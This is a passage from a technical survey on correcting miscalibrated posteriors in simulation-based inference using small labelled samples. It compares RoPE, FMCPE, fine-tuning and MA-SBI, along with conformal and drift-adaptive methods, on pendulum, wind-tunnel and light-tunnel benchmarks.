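The factor for subtraction does not depend on the size of the bias. Widening alone requires a factor of 1.86 for a bias of 2 and 3.39 for a bias of 5, even if the user knows the bias exactly. Five labelled cases are therefore enough for subtraction to give a shorter interval at a bias of 2, and ten are enough at a bias of 1.

In the sensor example with 24 readings per object, the posterior mean is on average 0.96 too low and the posterior standard deviation is 0.20. Suppose a laboratory has independent measurements of ten objects whose true values follow the prior. Recentring the posterior with these measurements gives a 95% interval of about $\pm0.47$, compared with $\pm1.29$ for widening alone and $\pm1.96$ for the prior. Without the independent measurements, the laboratory would see that its readings average about 1 below the simulated ones, but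 it could not tell whether the sensor or the objects caused the difference.

Conformal prediction can also recentre the interval if the user ranks the signed errors and sets the lower and upper limits separately. Each limit is then allowed only half of the permitted misses, so a 90% interval needs at least 19 cases instead of 9, and a 95% interval needs 39. If the user subtracts the average error first, the average and the threshold should be calculated from different cases. Otherwise the calibration errors will look smaller than errors on new cases.

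Subtraction works less well when the bias varies. If the bias is 0 in half the cases and 5 in the other half, subtracting the average of 2.5 leaves a bias of 2.5 in one direction or the other. A factor of 2.1 then gives 95% coverage in both halves. This is a clear improvement on 3.2, but every interval still has the wrong centre. If the bias depends on something visible in the observation, a model can learn a correction that also depends on it from labelled cases, as RoPE does for a simulator's posterior.

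### Drift after calibration

A correction estimated from a calibration set applies to one trained network, under the conditions in which the set was collected. Those conditions can change as instruments age, lighting changes, and users take more readings. The increase in readings alone can make a correction factor wrong, even if it was right for fewer readings.

Tomani and colleagues studied this with photographs that they rotated, blurred or otherwise distorted by increasing amounts. Calibrators fitted on clean images left the models highly overconfident on distorted ones. To correct this, they added random noise of varying strength to the calibration images before fitting. For one network trained on small photographs in ten classes, the average ECE over all the distortions was 0.323 without calibration, 0.158 with a temperature fitted on clean images and 0.053 with one fitted on noisy images.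 For a network of the same type trained on a larger image collection, however, fitting the temperature on noisy images instead of clean ones raised the ECE from 0.045 to 0.093.

Another option is to keep adjusting. Adaptive conformal inference changes the working level $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last region missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 90% and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and so enlarges the next region, while a hit raises it by 0.001. The level settles where there are nine hits for every miss, whatever the cause of the misses.

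Argüello Ron and colleagues ran this method on the real terrain patches. At a nominal coverage of 90%, its prediction sets contained the true class for 90.7% of the patches and included an average of 3.5 of the five classes. It was the only method whose sets were informative at every coverage level, but it was also the only one that was given the true label of each real patch after predicting it, for more than 10,000 patches. A robot in a collapsed building would not receive those labels, and Dolgov makes the same objection for spacecraft.

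When labels arrive only occasionally, averaging the signed errors can detect a bias more reliably than counting interval misses. Suppose a user checks 20 new cases after a bias of one standard deviation has appeared. An alarm that sounds at four or more misses of the 95% interval has a false-alarm rate of 1.6% but detects the bias only 45% of the time. The average signed error of the same cases has a standard error of 0.22, so the bias is about 4.5 standard errors. An alarm based on that average, with the same false-alarm rate, detects the bias 98% of the time. The average also estimates how much to subtract from future predictions.

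## Correcting the prediction itself with a small real sample

Subtracting one number removes a bias only if the bias is the same for every observation. In the pendulum benchmark that Wehenkel and colleagues use, the bias varies. The task is to infer a pendulum's amplitude and frequency from 200 measurements of its position. The simulator ignores friction, while the "real" data, which are also simulated, include it. Suppose the measurements cover ten seconds and the swing decays at a rate of 0.1 per second. A least-squares fit of a steady oscillation then gives about 63% of the true starting amplitude. At a decay rate of 0.5 per second, it gives about 20%. The error grows with both the amplitude and the decay rate, and the decay is visible in the measured curve. A good correction therefore has to use the whole observation, and the methods below are designed to learn one from a few labelled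 pairs.

### How RoPE matches real observations to simulations

RoPE keeps the posteriors learned from simulation but changes which of them it uses for a real observation. It first runs ordinary NPE on simulated pairs, training an embedding network $h$ to produce short codes and an inference network to turn those codes into posteriors $q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$.

The labelled pairs come in at the second step. RoPE copies the embedding network and fine-tunes the copy, $g$, so that a real observation gets the code that a simulation with the same $\theta$ would get. For each calibration pair $(\theta_i,y_i)$ it runs the simulator several times at the known $\theta_i$, averages the resulting codes, and trains $g$ to minimise

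$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|g(y_i)-\mathbb E[h(x)\mid\theta_i]\big\|.$$

A fifth of the calibration set is held back to decide when training should stop.

Next, RoPE takes the $m$ real observations that need a prediction, generates $N$ new simulations, and matches the two groups by optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The cost $C_{ij}$ of matching observation $y_i$ to simulation $x_j$ is the distance between their codes, $\|g(y_i)-h(x_j)\|$. The result is a table of weights $P_{ij}$ that minimises

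$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}+\gamma\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where every real observation has total weight $1/m$ and every simulation has total weight $1/N$. Finally, RoPE averages the simulator's posteriors using these weights:

$$\hat p(\theta\mid y_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}mP_{ij}\,q_\phi(\theta\mid x_j).$$

The inference network only ever receives simulations, so it never has to extrapolate to a real observation.

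In tests by Wehenkel and colleagues, feeding the fine-tuned codes into the inference network without any matching gave poor results on five of six tasks. A likely reason is that fine-tuning shifts the posterior without changing its width. The inference network treats the corrected code as exact and returns a posterior as narrow as it would for a simulation, although a code learned from a few labels still contains errors.

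### Widening with a control

$\gamma$ determines how widely RoPE spreads the weights across simulations. With a small $\gamma$, the posterior for each real observation draws on a few similar simulations and can be overconfident. With a very large $\gamma$, all simulations count equally, so the result is the average of all their posteriors, which is the prior. The user therefore controls how much RoPE widens its predictions by choosing $\gamma$.

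The sensor with the imaginary offset shows the effect. Suppose that a laboratory takes 24 readings of each of many objects, whose true values follow a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that fine-tuning has removed the offset from the codes completely. If squared distance replaces distance as the cost, exact formulas exist:

| $\gamma$ | Posterior mean, as a share of the exact one | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval |
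|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.29 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.50 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 35% | 0.94 | 99.4% |
| very large | 0% | 1.00 | 95% |

Raising $\gamma$ widens the posterior and also pulls its centre towards the prior mean. Coverage is exact at both ends of $\gamma$'s range and too high in between. At RoPE's default of $\gamma = 0.5$, the 95% interval is about ±0.98, compared with ±0.47 after subtracting an offset estimated from ten labelled objects. The extra width is useful because real fine-tuned codes are imperfect, and it absorbs some of their errors.

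Wehenkel and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on one of their real tasks, the light tunnel described below. When $\gamma$ was about 5 or higher, the posterior stayed close to the prior and extra labels barely changed it. At lower values, both coverage and log score improved as the calibration set grew. They recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 1, ideally chosen using held-out labelled cases.

Requiring every simulation to have the same total weight also pulls the posteriors towards the prior. It makes the posteriors of all the real observations average out to the prior, which is correct only if the prior is right. If the true values average 1 below the prior mean, RoPE's posterior means average 1 too high, however many labelled pairs were used for fine-tuning. Wehenkel and colleagues therefore offer a version that can discard some simulations. On the pendulum, it did worse than the strict version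 when the prior was right, and better as the prior became more wrong.

Discarding simulations helps when the prior is too broad, but not when it is too narrow. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* includes a wind-tunnel test in which the simulations covered only hatch positions between 10 and 20, while the test cases ranged from 0 to 45. RoPE did not improve with more labels. It averages posteriors that all lie between 10 and 20, so it cannot reach the remaining 78% of positions.

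### Predictions that depend on the rest of the batch

Because RoPE matches whole groups, its posterior for one observation depends on which other observations are in the batch. With a single observation, the equal-weight rule gives every simulation the same weight, so the posterior is just the prior. With 12 observations, no simulation can contribute more than $12/N$ to any one posterior, so each posterior mixes at least a twelfth of the $N$ simulations, which is far too many if the data are informative.

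This may partly explain a very poor result for RoPE in *MA-SBI* (2026). Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues found no public code for RoPE, so they re-implemented it from its published description. They applied it to 12 test observations of SLCP, the five-parameter benchmark that Cannon and colleagues also used, and measured how often a classifier could tell samples of each posterior from samples of the correct one, where 0.5 is ideal. Uncorrected NPE scored 0.76 and RoPE about 0.90, with or without fine-tuning. Increasing the batch to 200 observations lowered RoPE's score only to about 0.86, so batch size explains at most part of the failure. Wehenkel and colleagues used 2,000 test observations in their experiments.

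In 2025, Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues developed a version of RoPE for the many users who need an answer for each observation as it arrives. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, it learns from optimal transport on small batches during training and can then handle new observations one at a time. It still needs labelled pairs and makes the same assumption as RoPE about how real and simulated observations are related.

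### The assumption behind the averaging

RoPE assumes that once the matching simulated observation $x$ is known, the real observation $y$ carries no further information about $\theta$. Under this conditional independence, the true posterior is an average of simulator posteriors:

$$p^*(\theta\mid y)=\int p(\theta\mid x)\,p(x\mid y)\,dx.$$

One can think of the real observation as a distorted copy of a simulated one. Friction or a blurred lens may distort it in complicated ways, but the distortion must not depend on $\theta$ except through $x$.

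*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* gives a case where this fails. Suppose $\theta$ has two components that are independent in the prior, and the simulated observation $x$ depends only on $\theta_1$ while the real observation $y$ depends on both. Every simulator posterior then leaves $\theta_2$ at its prior, and so does every average of those posteriors. For example, a wind-tunnel simulator that left out the hatch would give the same hatch prediction for every pressure curve. That prediction would be calibrated but uninformative, and labelled pairs could not improve it, even if they showed a clear relation between pressure and hatch position.

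The averaging also cannot sharpen a posterior, because the entropy of an averaged distribution is at least the average entropy of the distributions that go into it. If the simulator exaggerates the measurement noise, RoPE's posteriors will therefore be too wide as well.

Wehenkel and colleagues defend the assumption because it limits what RoPE can learn from a small sample. Ten labelled curves may contain accidental patterns, such as a drift in the barometer readings while the experimenter opened the hatch step by step. A network free to learn anything from those curves could rely on the drift, whereas RoPE is limited to explanations that the simulator supports. Wehenkel and colleagues also report good results on two real tasks where they think the assumption holds only partly.

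### Fine-tuning the whole network

A more direct method is to continue training the posterior network on the real pairs. Krouglova and colleagues (2026) first train NPE on low-fidelity simulations that take little compute, then fine-tune it on a small number of accurate samples from a compute-intensive simulator or from real measurements. This approach requires neither conditional independence nor a batch of test observations, and it can in principle learn any relation between $y$ and $\theta$.

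This freedom is a problem when there are few pairs. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* compared the approach with its own method and found that the approach often gave posteriors that were too sharp and missed the true value, especially with 10 or 50 pairs. On an artificial Gaussian problem, it gave posteriors with several peaks when the correct posterior had one. The paper suggests that the embedding network may be the cause, because it learned its codes from simulations and can give misleading codes for real observations. The pendulum results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning estimated the frequency well but got the amplitude wrong, and friction mainly affects the amplitude.

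Overfitting would produce the same symptom even with perfect codes. Consider a linear correction with $p$ adjustable numbers, fitted to $n$ labelled cases with normal errors. The fit adapts to those particular cases, so the remaining errors average $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$ when squared, while errors on new cases with similar inputs average $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$. A model that takes its stated width from its training errors, as the NPE objective does, is therefore overconfident. If a fifth of the pairs are set aside for validation, as in both RoPE and the tests described here, the nominal 95% interval has the following coverage:

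| Labelled pairs | Pairs used for fitting | 1 adjustable number | 4 adjustable numbers | 20 adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 87% | 68% | 0% |
| 50 | 40 | 94% | 92% | 73% |
| 200 | 160 | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 95% | 95% | 94% |

In the top right cell, 20 adjustable numbers fit 8 cases perfectly, so the training errors and the stated width are both zero. A neural network has many thousands of adjustable weights. Stopping training early keeps it from using all of that freedom, but the calculation shows why a method that learns both the centre and the width from the same few labels tends to be overconfident.

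### FMCPE: one flow for the observation, one for the posterior

*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* proposes FMCPE, which also learns from real pairs without assuming conditional independence but starts from a better guess. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity for every position and time. Samples from a starting distribution follow these velocities from time 0 to time 1 and end up distributed like the target.

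The first flow maps real observations into the simulator's domain. For each calibration pair $(\theta_1,y)$, FMCPE runs the simulator at the known $\theta_1$ to get a simulated counterpart $x_1$. The flow learns to map random points near $y$ to these counterparts. Given a new observation, it produces a plausible simulated version $\tilde x$, and FMCPE then draws a sample $\theta_0$ from the ordinary NPE network's distribution $q_\phi(\theta\mid\tilde x)$.

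The second flow moves $\theta_0$ towards the truth. Training draws a time $t$ between 0 and 1, places a point on the straight line between the two values, $\theta_t=(1-t)\theta_0+t\theta_1$, and minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|u(t,\theta_t,y)-(\theta_1-\theta_0)\big\|^2,$$

where $u$ is the learned velocity. To make a prediction, the user starts from many samples $\theta_0$ and follows $d\theta_t/dt=u(t,\theta_t,y)$. The resulting samples form the corrected posterior. If the first guess is already close, the second flow has little left to learn, which is the reason for expecting it to manage with few pairs.

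The sensor example shows that the second flow is needed even when the first is perfect. The new simulation at $\theta_1$ has the same true value as the real readings but its own noise, so a posterior based on it counts the noise twice. With 24 readings, a perfect first flow followed by exact NPE gives a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with the correct 0.20. The second flow has to narrow this posterior, which RoPE's averaging could not do.

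An appendix experiment measures how much the second flow contributes when real observations depend on $\theta$ directly. It uses five parameters, 1,000 calibration pairs and a number $\alpha$ that sets how strong that direct effect is. As before, a score of 0.5 means a classifier cannot distinguish the result from the truth.

| Direct effect $\alpha$ | Both flows | First flow only |
|---|---|---|
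| 0 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The advantage of using both flows grows with $\alpha$. But the full method's scores also worsen over this range, so violations of the independence assumption still hurt it even though it no longer makes that assumption. At $\alpha=5$ its score improved again, to 0.55, perhaps because the real observation then reveals $\theta$ so clearly that the simulator hardly matters.

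### The wind tunnel and the light tunnel

Most benchmarks for these methods use a second simulator in place of real data. Two use real apparatus with known settings, built by Gamella and colleagues. One is the wind tunnel with the adjustable hatch, where each pressure curve has 50 readings. The other is a light tunnel, where a camera photographs a lamp through two polarising filters. The light-tunnel task is to infer the lamp's red, green and blue settings and the fraction of light that the filters let through, which depends on the angle between them. The simulator draws a plain hexagon in the dimmed colour and leaves out other optical effects.

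Wehenkel and colleagues introduced both as tests of misspecified SBI, alongside the pendulum and three other artificial problems. Each used 2,000 labelled test cases. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.5, only RoPE was consistently calibrated or slightly underconfident while also clearly more informative than the prior, even with very few labels. The comparison included noisy NPE and two simple supervised methods: a small network trained only on the labelled pairs, and NPE trained on simulated and real pairs together. With more labels, the two supervised methods matched or outperformed RoPE on most tasks, though they remained more overconfident. On the light tunnel, RoPE was still best with more than 1,000 labels.

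In one ablation, Wehenkel and colleagues removed the fine-tuning step, so RoPE used no labelled pairs and matched observations by their original codes. This version did about as well as the full method on the wind tunnel and two of the artificial tasks, but the full method could be much better on the pendulum and the light tunnel. Most of the correction in the wind tunnel therefore came from assuming that the prior is right. On the epidemic task, ordinary NPE beat every correction, which led Wehenkel and colleagues to doubt that the task is a useful test.

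*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* repeats the pendulum and both tunnel tests and adds a Gaussian problem with three parameters. Each method had 50,000 simulations and 10, 50, 200 or 1,000 labelled pairs, with five random calibration sets of each size. The main measures were the classifier score and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted pairs $(\theta,y)$ must be moved to match the true ones under the best possible matching. All methods improved with more labels. FMCPE performed best overall, and on the two real tunnels its lead was clearest with small calibration sets. With larger sets it was competitive or better.

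FMCPE takes longer to train than RoPE but draws samples much faster. For the wind tunnel, training FMCPE took 95 seconds with 10 pairs and 236 seconds with 1,000, compared with 7 and 38 seconds for RoPE's fine-tuning. Producing one sample for each of 5,000 pressure curves took about 0.4 seconds with FMCPE and nearly a minute with RoPE. For the light-tunnel images, it took 11 seconds with FMCPE and nearly four minutes with RoPE.

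Several details make FMCPE's lead less certain. The method labelled NPE in these comparisons saw only the labelled pairs and no simulations, so outperforming it is weak evidence for FMCPE. FMCPE is also sensitive to its learning rate. On the pendulum with 200 pairs, the best setting reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.0064 to 0.0026. The team chose the default learning rate from these pendulum results, which may have favoured FMCPE on that task. The evidence on coverage is weaker still. In the wind tunnel, none of the methods passed the rank test for calibration, even with 1,000 pairs. The team suggests that the task may be too hard or the test too small. The test also used a single training run.

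This seems to conflict with the first study's report that RoPE is well calibrated on the same apparatus. But the two studies used different measures, and the first study's signed area can miss errors that a histogram of ranks would reveal.

On the Gaussian problem, RoPE was closer to calibration than its rivals with few labels but hardly improved with more. An appendix suggests a simpler reason for this than the pull towards the prior: NPE had no embedding network, so RoPE had nothing to fine-tune. RoPE uses labels only for fine-tuning, so more of them could not have changed its predictions. The result is therefore little evidence of how RoPE uses labels when it can fine-tune.

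The three teams that tested RoPE reached very different conclusions:

| Who ran the test | Test observations | RoPE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Wehenkel and colleagues, who invented it | 2,000 | Consistently calibrated or slightly underconfident, and informative |
| The team behind FMCPE, with advice from RoPE's lead author | 2,000 | Behind FMCPE overall, with very flat posteriors on three tasks |
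| Arunkumar and colleagues, from the published description | 12, later 200 | Worse than no correction on SLCP |

In every case, the team's own method performed best overall. The choice of conditions also contributed to the differences, since a batch of 12 is about the hardest case for RoPE and a correct prior is the easiest.

### Side information instead of labelled pairs

In many applications nobody can measure the true $\theta$, even for a few cases. Arunkumar and colleagues propose using other information about the conditions of each observation, such as the instructions given to participants in an experiment or the health policy in force during an epidemic. Their method, MA-SBI, turns this information $z$ into a predicted error $\hat\delta(z)$, subtracts it from the observation, and passes the result to an unchanged NPE network:

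$$\hat p(\theta\mid y,z)=q_\phi\big(\theta\mid y-\hat\delta(z)\big).$$

The correction can only remove the part of the error that $z$ predicts. For a linear simulator with normal errors in $d$ dimensions, Arunkumar and colleagues show that it can remove at most a fraction $1-e^{-2I/d}$ of the extra squared error, where $I$ is the mutual information between the error and $z$, in nats. In one dimension, the maximum reduction is 63% when $I$ is half a nat, and zero when the text is uninformative about the error.

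The method was tested on five artificial problems, and the results here cover four of them, with 500 calibration points. In each problem, one of four regimes shifted the simulator's output, and a sentence described the regime. The scores give the share of the gap closed between uncorrected NPE and a version that knows the exact error. The RoPE scores are for a simplified version that matches raw observations.

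| Problem | MA-SBI | Simplified RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | 91% | 9% |
| SLCP | 93% | 28% |
| Epidemic with reporting delays | 87% | 99.8% |
| Reaction times under different instructions | 101% | 80% |

RoPE did best on the epidemic problem, where the delays rearranged the case counts in a fixed way that labelled pairs reveal fully and a short text does not. The other results show that knowing which error is present is very useful when only four are possible. They don't show whether an ordinary health bulletin would predict a simulator's errors as neatly.

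The claim that MA-SBI needs no labels also needs qualifying, because the method learns $\hat\delta$ by comparing each real observation with a simulation run "at the same inputs". In the benchmarks, these pairs exist because the observations treated as real are shifted simulations. But $\theta$ is one of the inputs, and for a real patient or epidemic it is unknown, so the matching simulation can't be run. When such pairs are unavailable, Arunkumar and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions within each regime. That comparison still can't always distinguish a wrong simulator from a wrong prior, since both can produce the same shift.

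A variant for real data estimates the error from the difference between an observation and simulations drawn from that observation's NPE posterior. On 284 two-week periods of COVID-19 data from four countries, it improved the average negative log score of the observed data from 6.93 to 3.16, largely by making the posterior broader. On reaction times from 21 people, where the simulator already fitted well, it changed almost nothing. Neither dataset has true parameter values, so these tests can't measure coverage of $\theta$. The variant would fail in the sensor example because the posterior compensates for the offset. With 24 readings, the variant would correct only 0.04 of an error of 1.

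### Correcting or resizing

Whether to spend a few labels on correction depends on how much of the error a correction can represent and how many adjustable numbers it needs. Suppose that the model's stated spread is right but its predictions have a bias with root mean square $b$, in stated standard deviations. Without correction, the average squared error is $1+b^2$. A fitted correction with $p$ adjustable numbers that can represent the whole bias reduces this to about $1+p/n$. Correcting therefore pays if

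$$b^2>\frac pn.$$

With ten labels, subtracting a constant improves predictions when the bias is above about 0.3, and a four-parameter correction does so when it is above about 0.6. The threshold is also 0.6 for a 20-parameter correction with 50 labels. A bias of 2 or more is common when coverage has collapsed, so even ten labels are usually better used for a simple correction than for widening alone, provided that the bias follows a pattern.

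Plotting the signed errors of the labelled cases against features of the observation is an easy way to look for a systematic pattern. In Dolgov's satellite images, the position errors grew steadily with distance, and a correction with two or three parameters could largely remove them. The rotation errors were spread over a wide range, and for errors like that, labels are more useful for setting the width of the predictive uncertainty.

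The flexible methods are worth their complexity when the pattern is too intricate to describe with a few numbers and labels are still scarce, as in the light tunnel. With thousands of labels, a network trained directly on the real pairs may do as well. If the prior is trustworthy and many unlabelled observations are available, RoPE's matching step may need no labels for fine-tuning. Wehenkel and colleagues suggest trying RoPE without fine-tuning first and using labelled cases to choose $\gamma$.

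None of these corrections guarantees coverage, but a user can add a guarantee by keeping some labels out of the fitting. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that conformal prediction works unchanged on top of a corrected posterior, but on its own leaves a biased posterior in the wrong place. With 50 labelled cases, a user could fit the correction on 30 and use the other 20 to set the size of a 95% region, which requires at least 19. With only ten, a conformal 90% region would use nine and leave one for the correction. The user then has to choose between a region with guaranteed coverage around a biased prediction and a shorter interval whose coverage depends on the errors being roughly normal.
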